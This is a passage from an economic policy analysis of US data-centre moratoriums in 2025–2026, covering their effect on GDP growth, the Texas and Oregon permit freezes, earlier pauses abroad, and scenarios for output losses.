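| Hatzius, quoted by Gizmodo | 2025 | AI investment | – | "Basically zero" | About 0% |
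| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025 | Computers, all software, data centres, power facilities | 0.75 | 0.14 | 10% of the first growth estimate, 70% of the latest |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | The same | About 1.2 | 0.73 | 35% of the 2.1% estimate |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, all software | About 0.9 | About 0.8 | 44% before imports, 36% after |

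Import-adjusted figures are the right measure of the effect on American output, and averages over several quarters are better than any single quarter. Carpinelli and colleagues' three quarters average about 0.37 percentage points, Soto and colleagues' two average 0.44, and Oxford Economics' figure for 2025 is 0.4. Knightley's 0.8 is higher, but it covers a later period, when spending was growing very fast. The best-supported range for technology investment from early 2025 to mid-2026 is therefore about 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points of growth a year, or roughly a sixth to just over a third of total growth. The lower half of that range fits 2025 better.

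The contribution of data centres alone must be smaller, because all the estimates behind this range, except possibly Oxford Economics', include general business software. It could have been close to zero in 2025, when imports offset most of the hardware, and was probably below half a percentage point even in the first half of 2026. Opponents of restrictions have good evidence that data centres dominate the growth of business investment, but the claim that they account for most of the growth of the economy depends on counting foreign-made servers as American output.

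## How much construction the restrictions stop, delay or move

Data centres' contribution to growth counts against restrictions only if the restrictions reduce construction. By October 2026 more than 300 American localities had paused or banned data centres, yet companies were still on course to add far more capacity in 2027 than in any earlier year. Most local restrictions covered places where nobody was about to build, or expired before a developer needed a permit. State freezes apply more widely, and Texas, the largest market, has already tried one.

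### Four outcomes for a blocked project

A project in an area with a new restriction can end up in one of four ways.

| Outcome | What happens | Loss to the locality | Loss to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | The owner already has the permits, or needs none of those on hold | None | None |
| Delayed | The owner builds on the same site, later | Jobs and tax revenue arrive later | Spending moves to a later year |
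| Displaced | The owner builds in another state or country | All of it | Little if the project goes to another state, most of it if it goes abroad |
| Cancelled | The owner builds nowhere | All of it | All of it, unless the money and workers find other uses |

It is hard to tell from outside whether a developer has cancelled a project or moved it. In July 2026 Diode gave up a planned data centre near Cedar Creek Lake, south-east of Dallas, and told county officials that the project did not meet the governor's directives or the community's expectations. The Office of the Texas Governor presented this as a success for his rules in a press release, *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026). Henderson County has lost the project either way. Whether Texas or the country has lost anything depends on what Diode does with the money next, and withdrawal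 announcements rarely cover that.

A delay can also turn into a cancellation if the developer's power contract expires or the intended tenant finds space elsewhere.

### Counts that mix the outcomes

Totals of "stalled" investment usually combine delayed and cancelled projects. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of stalled projects between May 2024 and March 2025, of which $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion delayed. A figure such as $130 billion stalled in one quarter needs the same breakdown to be useful. The capacity it represents is also uncertain. At roughly $55 billion per gigawatt, including chips, $130 billion is about 2.4 GW, but it could be several times as much if the developers' announced values cover only land, buildings and power equipment.

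Delays with other causes can also be mistaken for effects of restrictions. In spring 2026, a claim spread widely that half of the US data centre capacity planned for that year would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced it to a single Bloomberg article of 1 April about dependence on Chinese electrical parts, which other outlets repeated within days under sharper headlines. Even if the number had been right, it would not have been evidence about moratoriums, because the original article was about an equipment shortage.

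Large projects often run late even without restrictions. In May 2026 Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60 per cent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to arrive on time. Counting every late project in a moratorium area as delayed by the moratorium would therefore overstate its effect, perhaps by a lot.

Interconnection queues are an even worse measure. Before Texas began its audit in August, developers there had asked for 474 GW of grid connections, about 90 per cent of them for data centres, according to Dodge Construction Network. Record demand on the state's main grid is only 91.1 GW, so pausing 474 GW of requests delays a much smaller quantity of real projects.

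### Estimates from individual projects

The most careful public estimates come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data-centre industries. Its analysts keep a database of individual sites. For each site in a restricted area, they check which approvals the developer still needs and when. In September 2026, they found roughly 20 GW of planned capacity inside local restrictions and expected only 1.5 GW of it to be delayed (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, November 2026). Most of the rest either already had legal protection or would not need the affected approval until after the restriction expired.

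A month later, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported that more than 300 local bans had held up only three projects. It took the claim from a SemiAnalysis post on X, which credited the work to Maya Barkin, the first author of the November article, and noted that The Economist had cited it. By this count, about 2.3 GW of the 21 GW in moratorium areas was likely to be late, while companies were due to bring 38 GW into service in 2027. The September and October figures are therefore successive versions of one analyst's estimate, so their agreement does not corroborate it.

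The share of restricted capacity that faces delay rose from about 7.5 to 11 per cent between the two versions. The 2.3 GW equals about 6 per cent of all capacity due in 2027, although the three projects may not all have been due that year.

Barkin found that local bans tend not to cover a project's site, the permit it needs or the time when it needs it. A county's pause may not apply to a site inside a city's limits. A ban on rezoning doesn't affect a developer whose land already has the right zoning. A six-month pause ends before a developer who needs a building permit next year would have applied. Many towns that have no data centre also pass bans to keep it that way, which adds to the number of bans without affecting any planned project.

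A database of planned projects can show which of them a ban delays, but not which projects developers never proposed because they expected opposition. If a company avoids a county for that reason and buys land in a friendlier one, the database lists a project in the second county and nothing in the first. This hardly matters nationally as long as friendlier counties remain, because the capacity still gets built. It would matter more if restrictions covered most of the good sites.

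The October count also left out the freeze on environmental permits in Texas. The 2.3 GW estimate covers only local bans, so people who quote it as the effect of all American restrictions are misusing it.

### Why 2027 is mostly safe and 2028 is not

A large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A site due to open at the end of 2027 therefore had to break ground in the second half of 2026, and its developer needed land, zoning and most permits before that. The state freezes came between July and October 2026, too late to affect most of these projects. Barkin and colleagues estimate that 33.8 GW of capacity is due in the 20 largest states in 2027, and roughly three-quarters of it was under construction by 1 November.

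Construction has therefore not started on about 8 GW of the capacity due in 2027. A pause on new approvals could also affect projects already being built if they plan to run on gas turbines that still need an air permit. But most of the 2027 capacity would go ahead under any such pause. Only a halt to work under way, as in the federal bill, would stop it.

By the same arithmetic, a data centre due in mid-2028 would start construction between January and July 2027, when the Texas legislature will be debating new rules and Oregon's freeze will still be in force. Barkin and colleagues expect US capacity to grow by 62.2 GW in 2028, and construction had not started on most of that. Goldman Sachs expects 52 GW, according to its note of 24 November, which was summarised by Reuters and reported in Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026). After the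 election, the bank still predicted strong growth, but it acknowledged that policy changes could moderate it.

Economic data for 2027 could therefore look healthy even if a pause was about to cut building sharply in 2028. Good figures in the first year would not prove that the pause was harmless.

### Texas: an audit, a freeze and a thaw

Texas accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the capacity that Barkin and colleagues expect the country to add in 2028, or about 18 GW. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had courted the industry for a decade. In 2015 he signed a law exempting large data centres from sales tax for 20 years, and in November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development" at an event with Google. He changed course in summer 2026, when rural communities objected to new projects and he was running for re-election.

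#### The audit of grid connections

On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection. No project could move forward until the audit was finished by the Public Utility Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), its main grid operator (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, power use and generation, water and cooling, efforts to limit the impact on neighbours, and ownership, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A project that failed the audit would not be connected.

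The audit had a weak legal basis. Its questions about tax breaks, water, noise and ownership applied to projects of 25 MW or more, including cryptocurrency mines. At a Texas House hearing on 19 August, regulators conceded that they had no explicit authority over these matters and would rely on voluntary statements from developers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Regulators could delay a project while they waited for the developer's answers, but refusing it because of a bad answer about noise would have been much harder to defend in court.

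ERCOT was handling connection requests in groups, and the audit held up the first, known as Batch Zero. It contains 250 to 300 projects with more than 200 GW of potential demand, according to Schouest (2026) in *Is Texas Still Open for Data Center Business?*. About 90 per cent of the projects are data centres, and ERCOT staff said that none would move forward until mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Two hundred gigawatts is about eleven times what Barkin and colleagues expect Texas to add in 2028, so most of Batch Zero would not have been built by then even without an audit, and much of it probably never will be.

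KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that many other projects fell outside the audit. The biggest gap was for data centres that generate their own power and so don't need ERCOT. Nearly half of the new gas-plant capacity proposed in Texas would supply data centres directly, according to ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers. One such project, GW Ranch in West Texas, got its air permits before the freeze, so the freeze did not cover it. The permits are for a complex with 7.65 GW of gas, solar and storage on site, and the developer aims to deliver the first power in the first half of 2027, according to Energy Central's *Texas approves 'largest permitted data center campus' in the U.S*.

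#### The freeze on environmental permits

On 21 September Abbott closed much of that gap by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to issue no permits for data-centre projects until ERCOT and the state's water agency had finished their reviews. A developer with its own gas turbines could avoid the grid, but it would still need the commission's air permit for the power plant and stormwater permit for the construction site. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described the order as the latest in a series of escalating steps before the November election.

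For part of the short time it was in force, the Texas freeze stopped less than the governor said it did. Baddour (2026) reported on 19 October, in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*, that two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, had found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. An automated filing system had cleared some of the construction permits without anyone looking at them. The commission then suspended 17 approvals, shut the electronic system and made developers apply on paper.

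Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called for an immediate moratorium on new approvals and predicted that Abbott would lift his own pause after the election. Ten days later his office told the commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and by 16 November permitting had resumed. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) gives this timeline, and *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reported the restart the next day. By then ERCOT had answers from 433 of 465 large users but had published no findings.

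The freeze on environmental permits lasted eight weeks. Data centres take 12 to 18 months to build, so many developers could absorb the interruption by reordering their work. Barkin and colleagues had judged that some projects could do so even if permitting did not restart until mid-December. One of the first approvals after the freeze was an air permit for a plant of 35 gas turbines, totalling about 750 MW, to serve a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX plans on the Gulf coast. The freeze seems to have delayed that project, by at most two months, rather than stopped it.

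Texas is therefore poor evidence of whether statewide pauses do damage. Eight weeks of a freeze with gaps in it is too short a test. Developers also had good reason to expect the freeze to end soon, given Abbott's record and the calendar. A company that expects a short pause keeps its land, its staff and its place in the queue for turbines, but it might behave differently if it expected a pause of a year or more.

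#### What could happen in 2027

The audit of grid connections was still unfinished on 4 December, when KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that ERCOT was asking developers for permission to make their answers public. ERCOT aims to publish its findings on 10 December, and the utility regulators plan to discuss them a week later. According to Mesa, the legislature will sit from 12 January to 31 May, Hinojosa takes office on 19 January, and laws passed in the spring would generally take effect on 1 September.

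Hinojosa can replace Abbott's directives on her first day. She told a television station before the election that her moratorium would cover "any new permits" and last until the legislature had passed laws to protect Texans. Since winning she has sounded friendlier to business, telling CNN that she does not hate data centres. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought Abbott's rush of permits would make a quick deal less likely, because Hinojosa's party would press her harder to take a firm stand.

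Before the election, Barkin and colleagues had considered an unbroken freeze from September. It would have lasted about eight months if it ended with the legislative session, or close to a year if it ended when new laws took effect. Abbott's reversal split the freeze in two. Developers now have about nine weeks, from mid-November to 19 January, to get permits, and each permit moves a project into the unaffected group.

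A second freeze lasting *m* months would push at most *m*/12 of the 18 GW due in Texas in 2028 into 2029. This simple calculation assumes that the capacity would otherwise have opened at an even pace through the year, that every project still needs a permit on 19 January, and that each opens late by the full length of the freeze.

| Second freeze begins 19 January and ends | Length | Capacity pushed from 2028 into 2029 | Share of US additions in 2028 |
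|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May, when the session closes | 4.4 months | Up to 7 GW | 11% |
| 1 September, when new laws take effect | 7.4 months | Up to 11 GW | 18% |

The true figures would be lower, because some projects already have permits, some will get them before 19 January, and some could make up the lost time. GW Ranch shows how much capacity a single early permit can protect. But the figures also assume that the freeze only delays construction, which could understate the loss. A developer facing a second freeze within four months of the first might decide that Texas has become too unpredictable and build its next project elsewhere.

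### Oregon and the other states

Oregon's freeze is longer and has a fixed end date. The state first stopped data centres on state-owned land, then on 9 October extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits through 1 July 2027, according to Barkin and colleagues. That extension lasts nearly nine months, more than four times as long as the freeze on environmental permits in Texas. Both candidates for governor had proposed a pause, so the election was unlikely to end it early. The fixed date lets developers plan. The freeze won't delay a project that needs an air permit only in autumn 2027, but one that needs it in January 2027 has to wait about six months or move out of Oregon.

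Barkin and colleagues also calculated how much capacity the elections could affect in ten states that were electing governors and had large amounts of capacity due in 2028. Nine of the 20 nominees wanted a pause on new construction and the other 11 wanted conditions, with both parties split about evenly. If a candidate who favoured a pause had won in every state where one was running, those states would have held roughly 30 GW of the capacity due in 2028, nearly half the national total. If the less restrictive candidate had won each time, the figure would have been 5.7 GW, mostly because both nominees in Ohio and Oregon favoured a pause.

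The 30 GW includes every project due in those states in 2028, even those that already have their permits, so the freezes would probably delay less than that. Only about a tenth of the capacity inside the areas with local bans faced delay. State freezes probably delay a larger share, because they cover a whole state and hold up permits that nearly every big project needs, but nothing suggests that the share would be close to 100 per cent.

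*Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026) reports that in the midterms Democrats took governorships from Republicans in states with 37 per cent of planned US capacity. The change of party is a poor guide to whether those states will pause construction, because the two parties' nominees were about equally likely to want a pause. Among the winners, Hinojosa in Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia had campaigned for one. Wall Street analysts quoted in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) expected the results to slow building in some parts of the country.

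A pause in Texas would delay more construction, and displace less, than the experience with local bans suggests, because moving a project to the next county is easy but moving 18 GW out of the state would be much harder. Goldman Sachs expects data-centre growth to tighten the power supply only marginally in Texas and Georgia, but to strain it in the Mid-Atlantic, the Mid-Continent and the Northwest, and thinks those three regions may eventually have to turn some projects away. If Texas and Georgia both paused, companies would look for sites in regions with less spare power, where a displaced project might take another project's place in the queue instead of adding to the total.

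### Earlier pauses abroad

No American state pause has lasted long enough to show where blocked projects go, but several countries have had longer ones. Korolov (2026) noted in August, in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, that numerous jurisdictions worldwide had moratoriums. Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands have the longest records.

#### Singapore, 2019 to 2022

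Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. The island has little land and almost no renewable energy, and data centres were using about 7 per cent of its electricity. Existing sites, with more than 1 GW of capacity, kept running. The government lifted the pause in January 2022 and replaced it with a competition for a small amount of new capacity. Bidders had to meet strict energy efficiency standards. In 2023 the government chose four bids, totalling about 80 MW.

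Much of the building went to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait from Singapore. Johor had around 10 MW of data centres in 2021 and several hundred megawatts in operation by 2025, with much more under construction. It is close enough to serve users in Singapore with almost no extra delay, and its land and power are far cheaper. In 2024, Johor officials began rejecting a substantial share of applications because water and power were limited.

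Johor is the clearest case of displacement, but Singapore's pause did not cause all of its growth. The AI boom began after the pause ended, and Singapore is too small to have housed gigawatts of new servers even without restrictions. Low costs would have drawn some companies to Johor anyway. The case does show that companies can move a large amount of construction across a border within a few years when there is a cheap site nearby.

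A US state that pauses data centre construction is in a similar position to Singapore, in that developers can build nearby instead, but the alternative site is usually still in the United States. Under a national moratorium, the alternative site would be in Canada, Mexico or the Gulf, unless the federal bill's export rule kept the hardware in the United States.

#### Dublin, from 2021

In late 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to take account of local constraints when it considered new data centres. EirGrid then stopped offering new connections around Dublin, although Ireland never passed a moratorium. EirGrid expected the halt to last until about 2028. Developers who already had contracts could keep building and fill their halls with servers.

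The use of computing in Ireland grew by more than half during a pause on new projects, because companies had already secured capacity before it began. Data centres used 14 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22 per cent in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. A short or medium-length halt on new approvals in the United States would probably look much the same at first.

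Some developers around Dublin tried to get round the halt by connecting to the gas network and generating their own power, as developers in Texas have done. Others turned to other European markets, although it is hard to say how many of those projects would otherwise have gone to Ireland. In December 2025, after four years without new connections in the capital, the regulator replaced the halt with conditions. A large new data centre must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its demand, and must over time cover most of its electricity use with new Irish renewable power.

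#### The Netherlands, 2019 and 2022

Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer paused new data centres for a year from July 2019 because of pressure on land and the grid. The two municipalities then let building resume in designated zones, with a cap on total growth up to 2030. Developers knew within months roughly what the new rules would be, so the pause largely delayed projects rather than stopping them.

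The second Dutch pause was national and applied only to the largest sites. In February 2022 the government imposed a nine-month halt on new data centres of more than 10 hectares with a connection of at least 70 MW, and it later made the halt permanent. It exempted two areas in the north where Google and Microsoft already had big complexes, so the rule partly moves giant projects there from elsewhere in the country.

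The best-known cancelled project was a huge campus that Meta planned at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. The local council approved it in December 2021, national politicians objected, and Meta dropped it in 2022. That year Meta also announced a large data centre at Talavera de la Reina in Spain. It never described the Spanish site as a replacement, and it may have planned to build both. The Netherlands lost the investment either way, but public information doesn't establish whether the project moved to Spain or Europe ended up with one fewer data centre.

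#### What the pauses did to national output

No well-known study measures how any of these pauses affected national output, and such a study would be difficult. The pauses in Singapore and Amsterdam overlapped with the pandemic, which moved GDP by far more than data centres could. Ireland's GDP swings with the accounts of foreign multinationals, so the loss of a few building projects would not show up in it. All three pauses also began before the AI boom, when data centres were a much smaller part of investment than they are in the United States in 2026.

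The foreign cases are better evidence of what happens to projects. Companies kept filling the sites they already had, and at least some took new projects to nearby places with cheaper power. All three governments changed their rules when they reopened to new projects. Singapore rationed new capacity, Ireland required developers to supply their own power, and the Netherlands confined the largest sites to two areas. A developer waiting out a pause in Texas or New York will probably face new conditions too, and whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how expensive those conditions are.

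## What the economy would lose if construction stopped

A national law that stopped all data-centre construction at once would probably leave US output 1 to 2.5 per cent lower in the first year than it would otherwise have been. If the law let companies finish the projects they had started, the loss would be less than 1 per cent in the first year and up to about 1.5 per cent in the second. A state pause that delayed a few gigawatts of capacity would barely affect national output. The ranges are wide because they depend on how quickly builders, suppliers and lenders would move to other projects, and there is little evidence on that.

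### Why the growth share is the wrong number

The loss from a ban is the difference between what the economy would produce without the ban and what it would produce with it. Data centre construction's contribution to growth can be larger or smaller than that loss.

The gap between what data-centre construction contributes to GDP and what GDP would lose if it stopped is larger when the workers and equipment have other uses. If 10,000 electricians leave data-centre sites and wire factories instead, the contribution of data centres falls by everything those electricians produced there, but GDP hardly changes.

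Data centres' contribution to growth is smaller than the loss from a halt when spending is high but no longer rising fast, because a full halt takes spending to zero. In the second year of the earlier illustration, data centres added nothing to growth, yet a halt would have put $400 billion of American output at risk, or 1.3 per cent of GDP. The damage could therefore exceed the import-adjusted contributions of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, which opponents of the growth argument sometimes treat as a ceiling.

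A better estimate starts from the whole of the spending that would stop and then adjusts it:

$$\text{GDP loss} = S \times d \times k + w \times F$$

*S* is the spending that stops, and *d* is the fraction of it that pays for American output. The knock-on factor, *k*, is below 1 if freed workers and money soon go to other uses or if lower interest rates revive other spending. It is above 1 if idle suppliers and their employees cut their spending and other businesses lose sales as a result. *F* is the lasting fall in the value of shares, in dollars, and *w* is how much less households spend for each dollar of wealth they lose.

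### What a gigawatt costs, and how much of it is American

The earlier figure of roughly $55 billion per gigawatt is too high. The Brookings study behind it, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), explains that its $10 trillion total also includes spending on another 118 GW that companies would finish after 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. At that rate, a 50 MW facility costs about $2 billion rather than nearly $3 billion.

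About two-thirds of the $41 billion goes on computing equipment. The United States imports 70 to 90 per cent of this equipment, according to a World Trade Organization estimate cited in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion*, a 2026 analysis by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby. The table uses the midpoint, 80 per cent. For buildings and power, it uses a guess that a fifth of the spending goes on imports such as transformers and cooling units.

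| Part of a 1 GW campus | Cost | Assumed import share | American output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, including cooling | $11bn | 20% | $8.8bn |
| Power infrastructure | $2bn | 20% | $1.6bn |
| Servers, networking and other IT | $28bn | 80% | $5.6bn |
| Total | $41bn | 61% | $16bn |

So *d* is about 0.39, and each gigawatt left unbuilt reduces American output by about $16 billion before any other adjustment. That is 0.05 per cent of GDP, assuming GDP of about $33 trillion in 2027. Plausible changes to the import shares raise or lower the $16 billion by about a quarter.

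The building and its power supply make up less than a third of the cost of a data centre but nearly two-thirds of what its construction adds to American output. A rule that let companies put up buildings but not install servers would therefore do much less damage to GDP than the dollar figures suggest.

Imports held down estimated growth in the second quarter of 2026. The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model, which estimates growth before the official figures come out, put it at only 1.4 per cent because trade subtracted 1.3 points, according to Yardeni QuickTakes' *Booming AI Imports Depressing US GDP, Though Not Final Sales*. Imports for AI had risen even faster than American oil exports, while purchases by American households and businesses were growing at 2.9 per cent. If construction stopped, purchases would fall, but so would the subtraction for imports.

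### Crowding out in reverse

Critics say data centres crowd out other investment. If they are right, a halt would free electricians, transformers, memory chips and credit for other uses, and factories, housing and cheaper laptops would replace some of the lost output.

Business investment outside technology has been falling. Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, calculated that spending on computers and communications equipment rose by 61 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, while investment in other equipment fell by 17 per cent (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). These are presumably annual rates, which would mean that investment in other equipment fell by about 4.5 per cent within the quarter. Allen called the decline "worryingly broad-based" and concluded that total capital expenditure would have fallen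 without AI.

That conclusion assumes that the 17 per cent fall would have happened anyway. If data centres caused part of it by taking credit and equipment from other companies, investment without AI would have been higher than the figures for the rest of the economy suggest. The figures fit both possibilities equally well. Tariffs and weak demand could also explain the fall, and they would explain why it was so broad, since a farm-machinery maker competes with Microsoft for little except credit.

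Rapidly rising computer prices and shortages of electrical equipment are more direct evidence that data centres are crowding out other buyers. Within months, a halt to construction would benefit a hospital that needs a transformer or a new server room.

The evidence for builders points the other way. The op-ed *A data center moratorium would undermine America’s future*, in the Washington Examiner, cites figures from Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, showing that the backlog of construction work had fallen to its lowest level since early 2024, with the steepest declines among small contractors. Companies with few orders are not turning work away because data centres have taken all the electricians. If the boom ended, many of the workers it released would join a queue for jobs. The op-ed opposes a moratorium and picked its evidence accordingly, and a national backlog can hide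 local shortages around big sites. But it is a reason to doubt that other construction would quickly fill the gap. Building unions seem to doubt it too: Bernstein and Bloom (2026), in *The Data Center Pause We Need*, quote a Wall Street Journal report that unions were threatening to withhold support from candidates who opposed data centres. (Bernstein and Bloom themselves want a pause, and would use it to negotiate agreements with unions and communities.)

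*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, found that AI-related companies had about $200 billion of loans from private credit funds, which are not banks but lend directly to businesses. That was almost 8 per cent of such lending, too little to push many other borrowers out. The interest margin was also nearly the same for AI companies as for others, at 6.2 and 6.1 percentage points. But the hyperscalers' capital expenditure had roughly doubled in a year, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that in 2026 it was on course to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time, so they have to borrow more or draw down savings. AI companies are therefore probably crowding out other borrowers more now than in the data that Aldasoro and colleagues used, although they did not set out to measure this effect.

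Even where data centre construction has crowded out other activity, that activity would return slowly. An electrical transformer can go to another customer in weeks, but a manufacturer that shelved a factory because loans were expensive needs a year or more to revive the plan. Racks of AI processors have almost no other use. It seems reasonable to assume that other activity would replace less than half of the lost output in the first year and perhaps half or more in the second.

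### What the Federal Reserve could do

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can lower interest rates when demand weakens. Cheaper loans encourage companies to invest and people to buy houses and cars. Economists call the resulting recovery in spending a monetary offset, and it is the main reason the loss of one industry's spending does not normally lower total output for long.

Interest rate cuts would offset the loss slowly. In models of the US economy, cutting the interest rate by one percentage point typically raises GDP by very roughly half a per cent, and most of the gain takes one to two years to arrive. A full halt would remove spending worth 1.4 per cent of GDP before offsets. To replace that, the Fed would have to cut rates by nearly three points, and it would have to start almost immediately to do much good in the first year.

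The Fed might not want to offset the lost demand, because it also has to control inflation. If prices were rising too quickly when the halt began, it could welcome some loss of demand. A halt would reduce inflation a little by ending data centres' competition for memory chips and electrical equipment. However, it could raise the price of AI services later by reducing the supply of computing.

The loss also depends on unemployment. When unemployment is low, dismissed builders find jobs quickly, so the Fed has less to offset. When it is high, builders stay out of work for longer, but the Fed has a stronger reason to cut interest rates. This makes the outcome somewhat less sensitive to the state of the economy than it first appears. The worst case is high unemployment with high inflation, because dismissed workers cannot find jobs and the Fed is reluctant to cut rates.

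### Idle suppliers

When a contractor loses a data-centre job, it stops hiring equipment and buying concrete, and the workers it lays off spend less in local shops. CCIA multiplies the direct loss by 1.7 to account for these effects. The multiplier comes from RIMS II, a federal model of regional industries that traces who buys from whom but assumes that laid-off workers find no other work and that prices and interest rates stay the same. Those assumptions are acceptable for one county over a few months, but across the whole country over two years, other projects could use some of the freed workers and materials, and the Fed could cut interest rates. The 1.7 multiplier is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as the conservative figure CCIA calls it.

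In the scenarios below, *k* ranges from 0.6 to 1.5 in the first year of a national restriction and from 0.3 to 1.0 in the second. The low figures assume that much of the freed labour and money moves to other uses and that the Fed responds early. The high figures assume that knock-on losses exceed the recovery elsewhere in the first year and that the recovery only just offsets them by the second. These ranges are judgements, and readers who disagree can put other values into the formula.

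### Share prices

AI has also raised consumer spending by making shareholders richer. Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) estimated that AI investment, after subtracting technology imports, added about 0.3 percentage points to annualised growth in the first half of 2025. It estimated that extra spending due to higher technology share prices probably added a similar amount. A moratorium could reverse this boost to spending even if it stopped little construction. Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, told Salon (2026) that the wealthy Americans who gain most from AI shares also drive consumer spending, so a downturn in the sector could lead them to cut back.

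The stock market's fall after the November elections gives some idea of how much the economy could lose. On Thursday 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by 4.4 per cent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq by 5.5 per cent, the worst day for both since April 2025 (Mollman, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout*, 2026). Shareholders lost about $3 trillion. CBS News attributed the fall to concern that Democratic control of Congress could slow data-centre construction (*Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks*, 2026).

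That was only part of the explanation. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) pointed out that the market had risen strongly on Wednesday, when investors already knew about the Democratic victories. The Dow gained 3 per cent that day as oil prices dropped by more than 8 per cent. Overnight, South Korea's main index fell by over 5 per cent and Taiwan's by over 3 per cent. On Thursday, oil prices rebounded, and the chip companies Qualcomm and Arm each fell about 11 per cent after weak earnings in the technology sector.

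Wednesday's share prices are arguably clearer evidence of what investors thought about moratoriums. Shares in Vistra, which generates power, fell by 14 per cent and those in Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, fell by 13 per cent, while shares in some of the biggest technology companies rose. Investors seem to have expected restrictions to hurt the companies that supply data centres more than those that pay for them. A hyperscaler that builds less keeps its cash, and its existing sites become more valuable if its rivals cannot build either.

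Even if the whole $3 trillion loss had been permanent and entirely due to fear of restrictions, households would have cut spending by $45 billion a year, or about 0.14 per cent of GDP, assuming they spend 1.5 cents less for each dollar of lost wealth, the rate Knightley uses. This estimate is high, because foreigners own some of the shares and some of the spending would have gone on imports. The loss wasn't permanent either, as the Nasdaq recovered 1.1 per cent on Friday. A large one-day fall in shares reduces output less than the headlines suggest, but a fall several times as large that lasted for years would matter.

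### Three scenarios

All three scenarios use a cost of $41 billion per gigawatt, an American share of 39 per cent, and GDP of $33 trillion. The national scenarios also use Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of what companies would otherwise spend, which averages 3.6 per cent of GDP a year over 2025–2032. That is about $1.2 trillion a year, enough to pay for 29 GW.

That is in line with forecasts for 2027 but low for 2028. Goldman Sachs expects US capacity to grow by 26 GW in 2027, from 64 GW to 90 GW, according to 央广网's *美国数据中心抵制声浪愈演愈烈* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tom's Hardware gave 38 GW for 2027. Building the 52 GW that the bank forecasts for 2028, as reported by Business Standard, would cost about $2.1 trillion, or more than 6 per cent of GDP, if every gigawatt cost as much as a new AI campus. Large projects often run late, so actual spending will probably be well below that. If it is not,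 the losses in the national scenarios would be nearly twice as large by the second year. They would be much smaller if the boom were going to end by itself before then.

#### State pauses that delay 5 GW for a year

Five gigawatts is about twice what local bans were holding up in October, and a little less than the most that a second Texas freeze could push back if it ended in May. Spending falls by $205 billion in the first year the pause takes effect, of which $80 billion would have gone on American output. (Putting all the spending into one year makes the loss look larger than it would be, since owners normally spread it over more than a year.)

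Much of this would not be lost to the country. Schrager (2026), in *Expect more data center moratoriums*, argues that such restrictions slow growth, but also that "if one state doesn't build data centers, another will". If construction moves to another state, the country loses only the cost of the move and the delay, which can still slow growth. Servers meant for a blocked site can go straight to another data centre whose owner has been waiting for them. For this scenario, *k* therefore ranges from 0.25 to 1.

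This lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent in the first year. In the second year the delayed projects go ahead, so GDP is the same as it would have been or slightly higher.

A long pause in Texas would cost more. A freeze that lasts until September could delay up to 11 GW, putting about 0.5 per cent of GDP at risk before offsets. However, EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026) reported that Hinojosa's pause would exempt projects under construction. Fear of wider restrictions could cost the economy as much as the state pauses do, because a lasting $3 trillion fall in share prices would do about as much damage as the 5 GW delay.

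#### A national pause on new starts

In this scenario, Congress stops all new data centre projects for at least two years but lets companies finish those under way. Construction takes 15 months, the middle of the usual range. Owners spread the cost of the building and power supply evenly over those months and install the servers at the end.

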